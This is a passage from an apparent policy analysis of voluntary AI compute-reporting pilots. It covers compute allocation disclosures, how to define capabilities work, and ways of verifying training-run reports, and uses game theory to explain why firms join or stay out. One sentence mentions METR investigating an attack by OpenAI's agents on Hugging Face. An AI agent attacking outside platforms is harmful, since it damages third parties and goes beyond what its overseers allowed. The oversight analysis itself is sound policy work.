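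The company first logs every workload on its chips. Each entry lists the chip type, the hours used and the person or account responsible. The entry for a research job also lists its code and datasets, the agent that started it (if one did) and any jobs or agents it started. Without these links, an agent could launch hundreds of experiments that nobody connected with the original project. When the company serves customers, the log also records whether the conversations will be used for training, and it includes the transcripts unless the company has promised a customer not to keep them.

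Next, the company converts the hours on different chips into one unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. Going by peak 16-bit speed, an hour on one of the Grace Blackwell chips that trained GPT-6 Astra counts as about 2.5 H100-hours. But peak speed leaves out differences in memory. Nvidia's H200 does arithmetic no faster than the H100 but reads its memory about 1.4 times as fast, which helps a lot when the chip is used to answer customers' questions. A company that used H200s mainly for customers could therefore shift its percentages by choosing a different conversion. Larsen and Dean want each company to publish its ratios so that readers could at least see the choice.

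The company then classifies each job as capabilities work or not, using a mixture of AI and human judgement, and estimates how much of its compute was idle. Larsen and Dean give an example of the result. They invented the percentages, which do not come from any company:

| Use of compute | Share in the invented example |
|---|---|
| Serving customers, conversations not used for training | 19 per cent |
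| Serving customers, conversations used for training | 2 per cent |
| Software that checks for misuse | 4 per cent |
| Capabilities R&D | 64 per cent |
| Other R&D, including safety | 4 per cent |
| Idle | 7 per cent |

The 2 per cent counts as capabilities work because it helps to train later models, so the capabilities total is 66 per cent. The other R&D is 6 per cent of all R&D in the table, the same as Anthropic's safety share, so Larsen and Dean may have had that figure in mind.

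Finally, the company publishes the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks. Larsen and Dean would also have it publish the method, the conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, picked at random in proportion to the compute they used. With 30 independent draws, a project that used a tenth of the non-capabilities compute would have a 96 per cent chance of appearing at least once, so hiding a large capabilities project among them would be risky. The chance falls to 26 per cent for a project that used a hundredth of that compute.

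Larsen and Dean suggest that companies first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires from large developers, and later move it to financial filings or another channel with real liability. They published quickly because they thought the issue was urgent, and wrote that they were "not very confident in any given detail".

### What counts as capabilities work

Classifying jobs is the hardest step. Most of a company's researchers are trying to make a better model in some sense, and "better" can mean safer, more capable or easier to sell. Larsen and Dean count a job as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety, but they admit they can't give a crisp definition.

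In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to find a definition that reasonable experts would mostly apply in the same way, and under which limiting capabilities compute would substantially slow AI progress even if companies relabelled their work to get around the limit. They point out that the simplest definition meeting both requirements counts everything an AI company does. They still exclude some work from their definition, so that companies can spend their remaining compute on safety, and because outside access to models spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do.

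The exclusions include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". When in doubt, Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss real capabilities work. They are less concerned about how the definition treats jobs that use very little compute. That is reasonable for a limit on compute, although a small experiment can still produce a valuable idea.

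Honesty training, for example, is hard to classify as safety or capabilities work. A company might use reinforcement learning to teach a model to admit when it isn't sure of an answer. This makes the model safer, because people are less likely to act on its mistakes. It probably also makes the model a better researcher, because it spends less time on wrong answers. Larsen and Dean would count all of this compute as capabilities work, and Westover and Sheffield's preference for over-counting suggests they would too. Anthropic said only that it counts work as capabilities when the work helps both equally, which suggests it would count a project that helps safety more as safety work.

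Some history supports the strict approach. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, began largely as safety research, and companies then used it to turn language models into popular chatbots. But the strict approach also gives companies no credit for some of their most useful safety work.

Coding assistants raise the same problem on the product side. Adapting an assistant to a bank's old accounting software looks like narrow product development, since the result is of little use for building AI. Making the assistant better at long programming tasks in general will also please customers, but the company's own engineers and agents will use it to build the next model. That should count as capabilities work, even if the product team did it only for customers.

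These choices change the published figures a great deal. If a company has 100 units of R&D compute, of which 4 are plainly safety work, 6 are honesty training and 90 are capabilities work, it can report a safety share of 4 or 10 per cent, depending on the definition. Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping one or both of their exclusions if people find the boundaries too hard to apply. Their definition has to resist cheating because it would support a limit, and under a limit every unit has to fall on one side or the other. A pilot that only collects information has the easier option of listing mixed work on a separate line, which readers can add to either side.

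### The Institute for Progress's recommendations

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, started from a more sceptical position. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the means to pace automated AI development. The institute's August 2026 report found some evidence that AI was taking over more AI research, but little on whether this was speeding up overall progress. It noted that Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speedup. METR's review, which ended two months later, did find a speedup at Anthropic, partly by using scores for unreleased models that no outsider could have used. This tends to support the institute's view that policymakers needed more information from inside the companies.

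In a summary of the recommendations, Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, list five kinds of information that companies should share:

- the science of general AI progress;
- how well AI can automate particular AI R&D tasks;
- how far the company has got in automating its own R&D;
- how it manages the risks of doing so, and any incidents;
- the documents that describe how its models should behave.

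They want Congress to legislate on risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the behaviour documents. They want companies to voluntarily publish the scientific information and their progress in automating research. OpenAI voluntarily published such scientific information in 2020, when it described GPT-3's architecture, data and training in detail. A compute allocation disclosure seems to belong with the voluntary disclosures, alongside Anthropic's automation index.

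Fist and colleagues think the secrecy problem is manageable. Leading companies in America and China probably know most of the general technical facts already, so publishing them would not change who is ahead. Details of one company's automation are more sensitive, but they argue that the public interest outweighs this, and they would withhold only some facts about cutting-edge breakthroughs. Their argument about general facts is more convincing than their argument about company details, because a rival that already understands how agents speed up research may still learn something from exact figures on where a competitor uses them.

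Two bills from the summer of 2026 would cover models used only inside a company. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would periodically send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports on internal models that have shown, unprompted, that they can materially speed up AI research. For now, outsiders depend almost entirely on what *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, calls "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

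### Asking for both

A training run report takes a company little work to fill in. A full allocation disclosure takes much more, since the company has to log and classify everything its chips do. Anthropic's snapshot suggests that a large developer can manage this for one week, but 26 audited disclosures a year would probably be too much to ask of companies that can leave the pilot.

Single runs are also easier to compare, provided that everyone counts FLOP in the same way. Percentages can mislead even under a shared definition, because companies differ so much in size. A developer that gives 4 per cent of a million H100-equivalents to safety uses twice as much compute for it as one that gives 10 per cent of 200,000. Outsiders can partly correct for this, since Epoch AI publishes estimates of the total compute that five leading developers use. Those totals include rented chips, so they differ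 from what each developer owns (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). Pilot organisers could ask developers for their true totals in confidence.

Percentages protect companies' secrets better than reports of single runs, because a rival can do less with "64 per cent on capabilities R&D" than with the start date and size of a run. But a figure published every two weeks could still reveal a run, because the research share would jump when it started. A three-month average would mostly hide the jump. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which proposes a range of similar measures, says that some may be too sensitive to share with anyone but governments and auditors. Stock-market rules can also complicate reporting. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic might be unable to publish perplexity scores before its post-listing quiet period ended on 14 December, and that investors might ask why a new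 figure had not been in the prospectus.

The two kinds of report are useful for different things. A government that wants to test a dangerous model before release needs to know that the model is coming and when, which it can't learn from a percentage of compute. A list of runs could badly mislead a government that wants to know whether AI research is speeding up. A first pilot should probably keep the training run report as its main document, because it is cheaper, easier to define and more directly useful to the testers. But METR's finding is a good reason to add a short allocation statement every three months.

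The statement could fit on one page. It would give the company's total compute in H100-hours and divide it among full-scale training runs, other capabilities research, safety research, mixed work, serving customers and idle chips. The company could add the share of its research compute that agents used. Anthropic had to work out this share to produce its 12 per cent figure. The government could publish the percentages and keep the totals confidential.

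Officials could also compare the statement with the run reports. Suppose the company in the mock report had 100,000 H100s from April to June, or 218 million chip-hours. Its reported run used 12.5 million of them, or 5.7 per cent. If the company stated that full-scale training runs used 20 per cent, another 31 million chip-hours would have gone into runs it had not reported, about two and a half times as many as the reported run used. Those could be several runs below the threshold, or one run that the company should have reported.

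## How could anyone check the reports?

In the example with 31 million unexplained chip-hours, officials noticed the gap because two of the company's documents didn't match. A company that wanted to hide a run would make sure they did. Officials would need evidence from a source other than the company to detect the hidden run.

Erben and colleagues distinguish between a company reporting a run but understating its compute and a company not reporting the run at all. To check a reported run, officials start with the company, site, dates and compute figure, and see whether records match them. To check that the company hasn't left out a run, they have to know about every large group of chips it can use and what each was doing.

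At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 3.2 per cent of the 218 million that the company in that example had on its 100,000 H100s. To rule out a single undeclared run of that size, officials would have to account for about 97 per cent of the company's chip-hours. They would also have to be sure that it had no other chips.

A pilot is therefore best suited to checking declared runs. The companies have volunteered, so they can open their records, and most errors will probably be honest mistakes, such as giving the wrong peak speed or forgetting a stage of training. Both sides would also learn which evidence is useful while little depends on the result. American and Soviet scientists did much the same in 1988, when they measured each other's nuclear tests.

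### The company's own records

The simplest check compares the company's two estimates of the same run, one based on the model and one on the chips. Officials ask for the inputs to both formulas and redo the calculations. Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence that something is wrong. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a company that reported 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the mock run, half the true figure, might well pass. The company also supplies every input, so with care it could choose false ones that make the two estimates agree.

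Officials could then ask for the logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips. For the mock run, these should show 20,000 chips working on one job for 624 hours, or about 12.5 million chip-hours. The logs also reveal the names and timing of other jobs unless the company blacks them out. They are still the company's own records, but they are harder to falsify consistently than one number on a form because they contain thousands of entries made before anyone knew what an official would ask.

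An invoice is better evidence because another company holds a copy. If the compute provider charged $2.50 per chip-hour (an invented price), the bill for the mock run would be about $31 million. Officials need to see the type of chip and the number of chip-hours, but not the price.

A company that trains on its own chips has no invoice for a run, and its published accounts are much too coarse to replace one. The bill for the mock run would be about a third of one per cent of the half-year compute spending in Anthropic's stock-market prospectus. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not explain how it decides the split. Such accounts could support a company's statement of its total compute but can't confirm an individual run.

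All of these checks use existing documents and could start immediately. The European Commission has legal powers to request such documents, but a voluntary pilot would have to include access to them in its terms.

### What compute providers already know

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, studied what compute providers could tell a government about their customers. They read the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them. Because of Heim's part in all three, their paper is not independent of the 2023 pilot proposal or the study by Erben and colleagues. The records they describe fall into five groups:

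| Record | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | What it could help to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, times of access | Yes | Who ran the job |
| Billing data | Type of chip, hours of use | Yes | How much compute the customer could have used |
| Cluster data | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Whether the job looks like training, and its approximate size |
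| Machine data | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | The same, more precisely |
| Contents of the job | Code, training data, settings | No, by design | What the customer trained, and on what |

The billing data is the most useful for a pilot. Customers would find it very hard or impossible to alter, and it reveals nothing about the model's design. But it shows only how much computation the customer could have done. In the mock run, 20,000 chips at full speed for 26 days would perform 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the true total can't be higher than that. Over the usual range of utilisation, it is between 9.0 × 10²⁴ and 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The billing data alone could not prove that the run passed 10²⁵ FLOP, but it would show that the total was well below 10²⁶.

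Cluster and machine data could narrow the range and help to tell training from other work, because in a large training run tens of thousands of chips are steadily busy, exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet. Researchers have tested software that sorts jobs in this way, and one such classifier told ten model designs apart with 95 per cent accuracy on a research dataset of more than 3,000 jobs.

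Heim and colleagues warn that results like this may not carry over to a commercial data centre, where the hardware and software vary far more, and that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, of which ten are training runs that should be reported, and the software is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds. It would flag nine or ten of the real runs and about 50 harmless jobs. About five in six flagged jobs would therefore be harmless, and for each one the provider would have to ask a customer an awkward question. In a pilot, however, the developer has already said which job is the training run, so the software only has to confirm it.

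Heim and colleagues rate record keeping "highly feasible" and counting compute "feasible" for large runs. They think a provider could not check code or training data without looking at them directly. Erben and colleagues agree that the technical side is manageable but expect legal problems, since about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest a voluntary approach in which the developer asks its provider for the data and submits it as proof. This would suit a pilot well, because the developer's consent would resolve most of the confidentiality problem and the provider would only need to sign a short statement giving the site, the type and number of chips, and the dates.

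Such a statement is weaker evidence when the provider is not independent of the developer. Google trains its models in its own data centres, and other providers have invested in the developers they serve. A provider also knows only about its own chips, so it can confirm the run it hosted but cannot rule out that the developer had others elsewhere.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

An outside auditor can compare all of these records with each other and ask about anything that doesn't fit. Dean and Larsen make this the last step of their plan for compute allocation disclosures. They argue that the basic version of the plan is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under a limit would have a strong incentive to cheat. They think an audit with extra measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent, even with that incentive.

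Dean and Larsen predicted the 6 per cent figure by reasoning about how a robust audit would perform. They did not test one on a company, so it is best to treat the figure as a target.

Even an audit that met the target could be off by 6 per cent, which is large compared with a single training run. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, the company with 100,000 H100s could have 13 million chip-hours unaccounted for in three months. At 40 per cent utilisation, that is enough for a run of 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly bigger than the mock run. For a developer with a million H100s, the figure is 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An audit this accurate could show that a company had cut its research from 66 per cent of its compute to 20 per cent, but not that a large developer had reported every run above the European threshold.

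Dean and Larsen don't expect an audit to stop every kind of deception. They list lying executives and conspiracies hidden from the leadership as remaining risks, even if the company publishes its figures through a channel with penalties for false statements. But they expect a requirement to publish this way to make companies check themselves, because a chief executive and board who sign a disclosure will want to be very sure it's true. A pilot could get some of this benefit just by asking a senior executive to sign each training run report.

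An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can check activity as it happens, whereas an auditor usually reviews a period that is already over. Dario Amodei proposed this arrangement in September 2026, with independent groups such as METR as the evaluators. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes them as having ongoing, "employee-like" access to the company's internal systems, training processes and safety practices. In a reporting pilot, an evaluator could open the job scheduler on 13 April and compare it with that day's mid-run update. If another 15,000 chips were running unreported work, the evaluator could ask an engineer about it in person.

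This is the only one of the simpler methods that helps much with undeclared runs. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that auditors with similar access check whether the compute a company says is serving customers really is doing so. It also suggests that interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties. A voluntary pilot has no such penalties, so it would depend more on auditors' access.

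METR's review of Anthropic showed that an outside group can work with a developer's internal data for months, although METR was not auditing compute. METR also investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face in July. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investigation used $400,000 worth of tokens and that OpenAI paid for the credits. That doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI, but relying on a company for the means to investigate it limits an evaluator's independence. Stan also reports that California passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers by 2028.

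The White House accord of September encourages companies to work with outside auditors, but CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* found in October that nobody had settled how to fund embedded evaluators, how much access they would get or whom they would report to. OpenAI had just dismissed three employees, two of whom believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, staff who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less, and evaluators learn a lot from these conversations.

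Embedded evaluators could see almost everything a rival would want to know. So the pilot would have to vet them carefully and restrict what they pass on, perhaps to whether each field of the report is correct and whether there were other runs above the threshold.

### Power and network measurements

Measurements offer evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's paperwork. If each of the 20,000 chips in the mock run drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the run would draw 28 megawatts and use about 17.5 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 26 days. Erben and colleagues suggest using energy use to estimate how many hours the hardware ran, then using those hours to make a third estimate of the FLOP total. If the building's meter showed 35 gigawatt-hours, the chips or something else in the building must also have been doing other work.

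Electricity meters already exist and reveal little except how busy a site is. But their readings can't distinguish useful operations from wasted ones, or a training run from a busy week of serving customers. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, describes more elaborate devices that operators could add to existing chips. Some would measure power and detect tampering, and others would record how much data moves between chips. The board notes that none of them could confirm what the chips were computing.

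Nvidia's data-centre chips also produce readings of their own temperature, power draw, clock speed and memory use, known as telemetry. In 2026, Rahman and Tajdari trained software to recognise training from such readings, taken once a second. The software was right 98.2 per cent of the time across different kinds of hardware, as long as the operator acted in good faith. It needed no access to the model or the data, and collecting the readings did not slow the chips down.

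Telemetry is reliable only if the operator acts in good faith, because the readings pass through software the operator controls and an outsider can't currently tell whether they are genuine. That would be a fatal weakness in a treaty between rivals, but it is tolerable in a pilot, where telemetry would mostly catch mistakes.

A 2026 proposal would start by having publicly funded computing clusters publish their telemetry, with labels stating what each job was. This would give researchers realistic data for testing their methods, which the leading companies are unlikely to provide. The first candidate is Alps, a Swiss cluster with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, on which Swiss researchers trained an open model called Apertus. The aim is to improve the methods, and public clusters are suitable because their operators have nothing to hide. The obvious objections are that nobody is worried about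 these clusters, and that a company might later cite its own voluntary telemetry as a reason to avoid stricter checks. Britain could do the same with its AI Research Resource without needing any company's permission.

The most widely installed tool of this kind is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which is designed to enforce export controls. It verifies the identity and location of more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and Nvidia will require cloud companies outside America to install it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. It could confirm that the mock company's chips are in South Wales, but the operator would still have to explain what they were being used for.

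### Repeating part of the run

The most convincing way to check a report would be to repeat the whole training run. That would be too expensive, but an auditor can repeat samples of it. Developers regularly save copies of the model's weights during training, called checkpoints, in case the system crashes. The auditor picks a stretch between two checkpoints, loads the first, runs the declared code on the declared data, and sees whether the result matches the second. If the developer left a stage of training out of the report, it should show up as a jump between consecutive checkpoints.

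If the mock company saved a checkpoint every hour, its run would have 624 stretches. Repeating six of them would take 120,000 chip-hours, just under 1 per cent of the original compute. An auditor with 1,000 chips could do it in five days. If a tenth of the stretches were false, a random sample of six would have a 47 per cent chance of including at least one false stretch. To raise the chance to 95 per cent, the auditor would need to repeat 29 stretches, which would take nearly 5 per cent of the original compute.

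The recomputed results will not match the originals exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. The auditor has to decide how large a difference to accept, and a generous allowance weakens the check. The larger problem is that the auditor's machine needs the weights, the code and the data, which are the company's most valuable secrets. The machine would have to be kept on the company's premises or in a sealed facility that both sides trust. Recomputation also tests only the run that the company declared.

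This method is still at the prototype stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes a pilot recomputation system that the hardware firm is building on one rack of Nvidia H200s. The system combines network taps, which copy the traffic between machines, with DiFR, a technique for checking a model's outputs by generating them again. DiFR was designed for finished models, so a successful pilot would not show that the equipment can check a training run on 20,000 chips. Another firm, Lucid Computing, has fitted racks of H100 servers with instruments so that a government-funded red team can attack the verification methods. The red team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. Amodo reports no findings from either project.

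Cryptography may eventually let a company prove what it computed without revealing its secrets. Anthropic and several partners have built a prototype called FlashProve, which proves that a particular model produced a particular answer. They tested it on a 400-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 4. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the extra work at about 72 times the normal computing per chip. FlashProve doesn't cover training, but if a proof of training needed the same proportion of extra computing, proving the mock run would take its 20,000 chips about five years.

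Other designs exist only on paper. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* outlines a system that rival states could add to existing data centres. It was published as a working draft so that specialists could point out its flaws. The system has to work between governments that expect each other to cheat, which is far more than a pilot among volunteers needs.

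### Looking for runs that nobody declared

Checks on declared runs won't lead officials to data centres they haven't heard of. To find undeclared runs, officials need to know who has enough chips. Erben and colleagues suggest mapping large clusters and their owners using company announcements, reporting requirements and chip vendors' sales records. President Biden's order required companies to report any cluster with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second, about the speed of 100,000 H100s. Companies that rent out chips could identify their largest customers. Satellite images and other intelligence could reveal unreported clusters, but Erben and colleagues would reserve intrusive monitoring for high-risk companies that officials already suspect of persistent fraud.

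The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a stronger version, in which a developer notifies its government before a large run and the compute provider confirms the notice before providing the chips. The board considers this technically feasible, but it would detect undeclared runs only if nearly every large provider took part, and a developer with its own data centres would have to check its own compliance. In the longer term, chips could keep verifiable records of what they do. The experts' estimates for a version that states could use to check each other range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

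Employees may be a more realistic source. Dozens of people work on a large training run, and any of them could tell the pilot team that a report was missing. The European directive that Erben and colleagues cite protects people who report breaches of EU rules, but hiding a run from a voluntary scheme breaks no law. An employee who revealed a hidden run might therefore have no protection. The companies would have to promise in the pilot's terms not to punish anyone for telling the pilot team about a run.

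### What a first pilot could truthfully claim

With the company's logs, its two estimates and a signed statement from the compute provider, officials could say something like this about the mock run:

> We checked one training run. The compute provider confirmed that the company rented 20,000 H100 chips from 1 to 26 April. At normal utilisation, these chips would perform between 9.0 × 10²⁴ and 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations. The company reported 1.8 × 10²⁵, and its logs and the size of its model are consistent with that figure. We did not check whether the company trained other large models, and we have no information about companies outside the pilot.

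With an embedded evaluator, officials could add that a person with access to the company's systems had seen no other run above the threshold. If an auditor had also accounted for 94 per cent of the company's 218 million chip-hours over those three months, officials could set an upper limit on the size of any other run. At 40 per cent utilisation, the remaining 6 per cent could have trained a model with at most about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This limit would cover only the chips the company had disclosed.

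## Why start voluntarily, and why would a company agree?

Officials could make even that limited statement about the mock run only because the company had agreed to open its records. Whittlestone and colleagues wanted compulsory reporting eventually, but recommended asking for volunteers first. Some reasons for starting with volunteers are much stronger than others.

### Reasons to ask before compelling

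The most convincing reason to start voluntarily is that nobody yet knows how to write the rules well. Depending on the definition, a company could honestly count the same run as 7.0 × 10²⁴ or 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which are on opposite sides of the European threshold. Parliament would have to amend the law to fix a poor definition, whereas officials running a pilot could change the form in an afternoon. Mulani and Whittlestone hoped that standards bodies would use the team's findings to develop compute and capability benchmarks for legal categories of models.

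This argument assumes that officials would see enough runs to learn from. With a few companies and a handful of runs a year, they would probably learn a lot about practical problems, such as late filings and shared chips. They would learn much less about how a determined company might get around a definition, because volunteers have little reason to try. The argument was also stronger in 2023, before the European Commission settled on its own definition, which a British pilot would now mostly be testing.

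A pilot can also start without legislation. Mulani and Whittlestone pointed out that the government's own 2023 white paper on AI regulation had raised the possibility of "statutory reporting requirements for models over a certain size". But a bill needs parliamentary time, while a minister can write to five companies immediately. This is a good argument for a pilot unless a government already has a bill ready, because then a pilot wouldn't save any time.

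In a voluntary pilot, officials would gain expertise and get to know people at the companies. Under a compulsory scheme, they would gain both later, when misreading a report could lead to a fine or a court case. Much of the expertise would be lost, though, if the two subject-matter experts were on secondment and left after a year.

The argument about trust depends on companies telling officials more when reporting is voluntary. Mulani and Whittlestone warned in a footnote that mandatory or duplicated requests may reduce the amount and quality of what companies share. That seems plausible, since a company's lawyers would make sure a compulsory report contained only what the law required. In a voluntary scheme, an engineer might mention an odd test result that the form doesn't cover, although the company could equally leave it out. Supporters also hope that reporting will become a norm, so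 that once three companies report their runs, a fourth has to explain why it doesn't. For that to work, the public has to know which companies have joined.

Whittlestone and colleagues put most weight on how little work the scheme would affect. This is an argument for a high threshold, not for starting voluntarily, since a compulsory scheme with the same threshold would exempt the same people. Starting voluntarily only makes a mistake in the threshold less harmful, because a small developer that falls above it by accident can decline to report.

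### What a company gets in return

Economists have studied a similar question for decades, because governments often ask companies to reduce pollution voluntarily. *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets* (Brau and Carraro, 2011) describes two broad motives. A company may win customers through a better reputation, or save money by avoiding regulation, getting technical or financial help from the regulator, or sharing information with other signatories. An AI company could value its reputation with hospitals, banks and its own staff, and could use government advice on protecting its model weights. Competition law makes sharing information with other signatories less attractive for AI companies.

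Regulators can also offer convenience. Innes and Sam (2008) contrast two voluntary programmes of the US Environmental Protection Agency. One neither relaxed normal enforcement for companies that joined nor increased scrutiny of those that stayed out. Members of the other, Performance Track, could report less often and got more flexible air permits and faster reviews of their water permits. A British pilot has few permits to speed up, but it could accept a copy of whatever the company already files in Europe.

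Avoiding regulation is the motive that economists have modelled most closely. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, considered a regulator and a polluter who negotiate while a legislature might impose a rule. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*, write out the condition for the firm to accept. For a firm that has done nothing so far, it comes down to:

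V ≤ p × L

Suppose, using invented figures, that reporting under the pilot would cost a company £1 million a year, and that reporting under a law would cost it £5 million because of lawyers, audits and the risk of fines. The company should join if it thinks a law is more than 20 per cent likely to pass without a voluntary agreement, because the expected cost of the law would then be more than £1 million a year.

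| Probability of a law | Expected cost of refusing | Joins a pilot costing £1 million? |
|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | £2 million | Yes |
| 20 per cent | £1 million | Indifferent |
| 10 per cent | £500,000 | No |
| 2 per cent | £100,000 | No |

If the probability falls from 40 to 10 per cent, perhaps because of an election, a company that joined for this reason should leave, or it could ask for easier terms. In their working paper *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), Segerson and Miceli show that with a single firm there is always some agreement that benefits both sides, but that a weaker threat generally produces a weaker agreement. At 10 per cent, the company would still accept a pilot that cost it less than £500,000. It might offer the compute fields, which are cheap to fill in, and drop the evaluation results. The pilot might therefore keep the same members but receive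 much less information from them.

The model doesn't quite fit the 2023 proposal, though. The polluter signs because signing prevents the law, whereas Whittlestone and colleagues presented the pilot as a first step towards one. If a law is just as likely with the pilot as without it, joining only adds £1 million to a company's costs, so the company would need some other benefit. Suppose that members can influence the definitions and set up their record keeping early, so that the law would later cost them £3 million instead of £5 million. Ignoring how many years each stage lasts, joining is worthwhile if p × £2 million is more than £1 million, which means the probability of a law must be above 50 per cent. A government that is honest about its plans therefore needs a much more credible threat than one that lets companies hope the pilot will replace a law.

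A company can also join and then not report. Glachant notes in *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* that governments have no legal means of enforcing most voluntary agreements. He finds that these agreements can still do better than legislation if lobbying of the legislature is very effective and neither side discounts future costs heavily. Patience matters because a company that breaks its promise saves money now and risks a law later. AI developers may not be very patient, because a company that believes the next two years will decide who leads the industry won't worry much about a law that comes after that.

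### Rivals that stay out

When a voluntary scheme needs several companies, each would prefer to stay out while the others join and prevent a law. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) works through an example with two identical polluters. Each normally emits 10 units and earns $100. The regulator wants to cut their total from 20 units to 16, and will impose a tax of $4 a unit if they don't make the cut voluntarily. If both join a voluntary scheme, each cuts to 8 units and earns $96. If only one joins, it has to cut to 6 units and earns $84, while the other still emits 10 units and earns $100. If neither joins, the tax leaves them with $64 each.

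If both firms join, either could leave and earn $100 instead of $96. If neither joins, either could join alone and earn $84 instead of $64. The only stable result is therefore that one firm joins, and it earns less than the one that stays out. Dawson and Segerson show that when there are more firms, some still generally join, the rest benefit, and the industry meets the target. A harder target can change this. If the firms have to get down to 12 units, a firm that joins alone earns $36, the same as under the tax, so it has no particular reason to join.

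One polluter can cut emissions further to make up for another, but Anthropic can't report Google's training runs. If half the large developers stay out of a pilot, the other half can't make up for the missing reports, however carefully they report their own runs. The pilot might still satisfy politicians enough that they don't pass a reporting law, and officials would then know nothing about the runs of the companies that stayed out.

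How unfair this is to the members depends on what reporting costs. Filling in the form is cheap for a company that trains models at this scale, but giving a month's notice before training could be very expensive. If the company in the mock report got 20,000 chips early and had to leave them idle for 30 days, it would waste 14.4 million chip-hours, worth $36 million at the invented price of $2.50 per chip-hour. A rival outside the pilot could start at once. Fist and colleagues propose that AI policies should avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious developers, and a strict notice period in a voluntary scheme would disadvantage them in this way. The pilot should let a company file and start on the same day if its plans change.

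### What silence reveals

Companies that stay out might reveal that their safety practices are weak, according to an argument that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981. Suppose that four developers have safety practices that officials would score at 90, 70, 50 and 30 if they could see them. If nobody reports, officials assume that each company is average, with a score of 60. The company with 90 therefore reports to avoid being underrated. Officials now know that the other three average only 50, so the company with 70 reports too. That brings the average of the last two down to 40, so the company with 50 also reports. The company with 30 can stay silent, but everyone can infer that it has the lowest score.

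In theory, every seller with something good to show will show it, and buyers will assume the worst of the others. Economists call this "unravelling". *Quality Disclosure and Certification: Theory and Practice* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) explains that governments then needn't require disclosure. But it lists eight assumptions behind this result, and they often don't hold in real markets. Restaurants, for instance, usually haven't posted their hygiene reports until the law required it.

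Several of the assumptions look doubtful for training runs. One is that disclosure is free. If it isn't, only companies with good enough results will disclose, and a silent company may be merely average. Another is that disclosure won't hurt the industry as a whole. Dranove and Jin give the example of a company that makes less harmful cigarettes, which still gains nothing by publishing the long-term harm because doing so would put people off smoking altogether. An AI company with fairly good results on dangerous-capability tests might keep quiet for the same reason. A company that does well this year may also hesitate to start reporting if it expects to do worse next year, when stopping would attract attention.

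Companies also have to know what their audience will see as good news. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), a summary of research on corporate disclosure, is about companies that aren't sure what their audience wants to hear. A very large training run may impress investors but alarm officials, so a company can't easily tell whether reporting one will help it.

The most serious problem is that a company with no training run above the threshold this year files nothing, and so does a company that is hiding one. Most companies that don't file have nothing to report, so officials can't treat a missing report as a sign of a hidden run. Every participating company should therefore file each quarter, even if only to state that it has trained nothing above the threshold. A company hiding a run would then have to sign a false statement, which is riskier than failing to file.

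People are also less suspicious than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had volunteers play a game in which one player could reveal private information to another. The informed players revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. They expected to get away with it, and on average they judged the other players accurately. Many of the receiving players were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Officials would get very little such feedback, since they may never find out what a silent company was doing.

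An article on VoxEU, a site where economists discuss their research, recommends that policymakers help customers "understand the sound of silence". For a pilot, the government could publish the names of the companies it invited and note which joined, which declined and which didn't reply. Journalists could then ask the companies that didn't join about it, which they couldn't do if they had only a list of members and didn't know who else had been invited.

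### Does a pilot attract the wrong companies?

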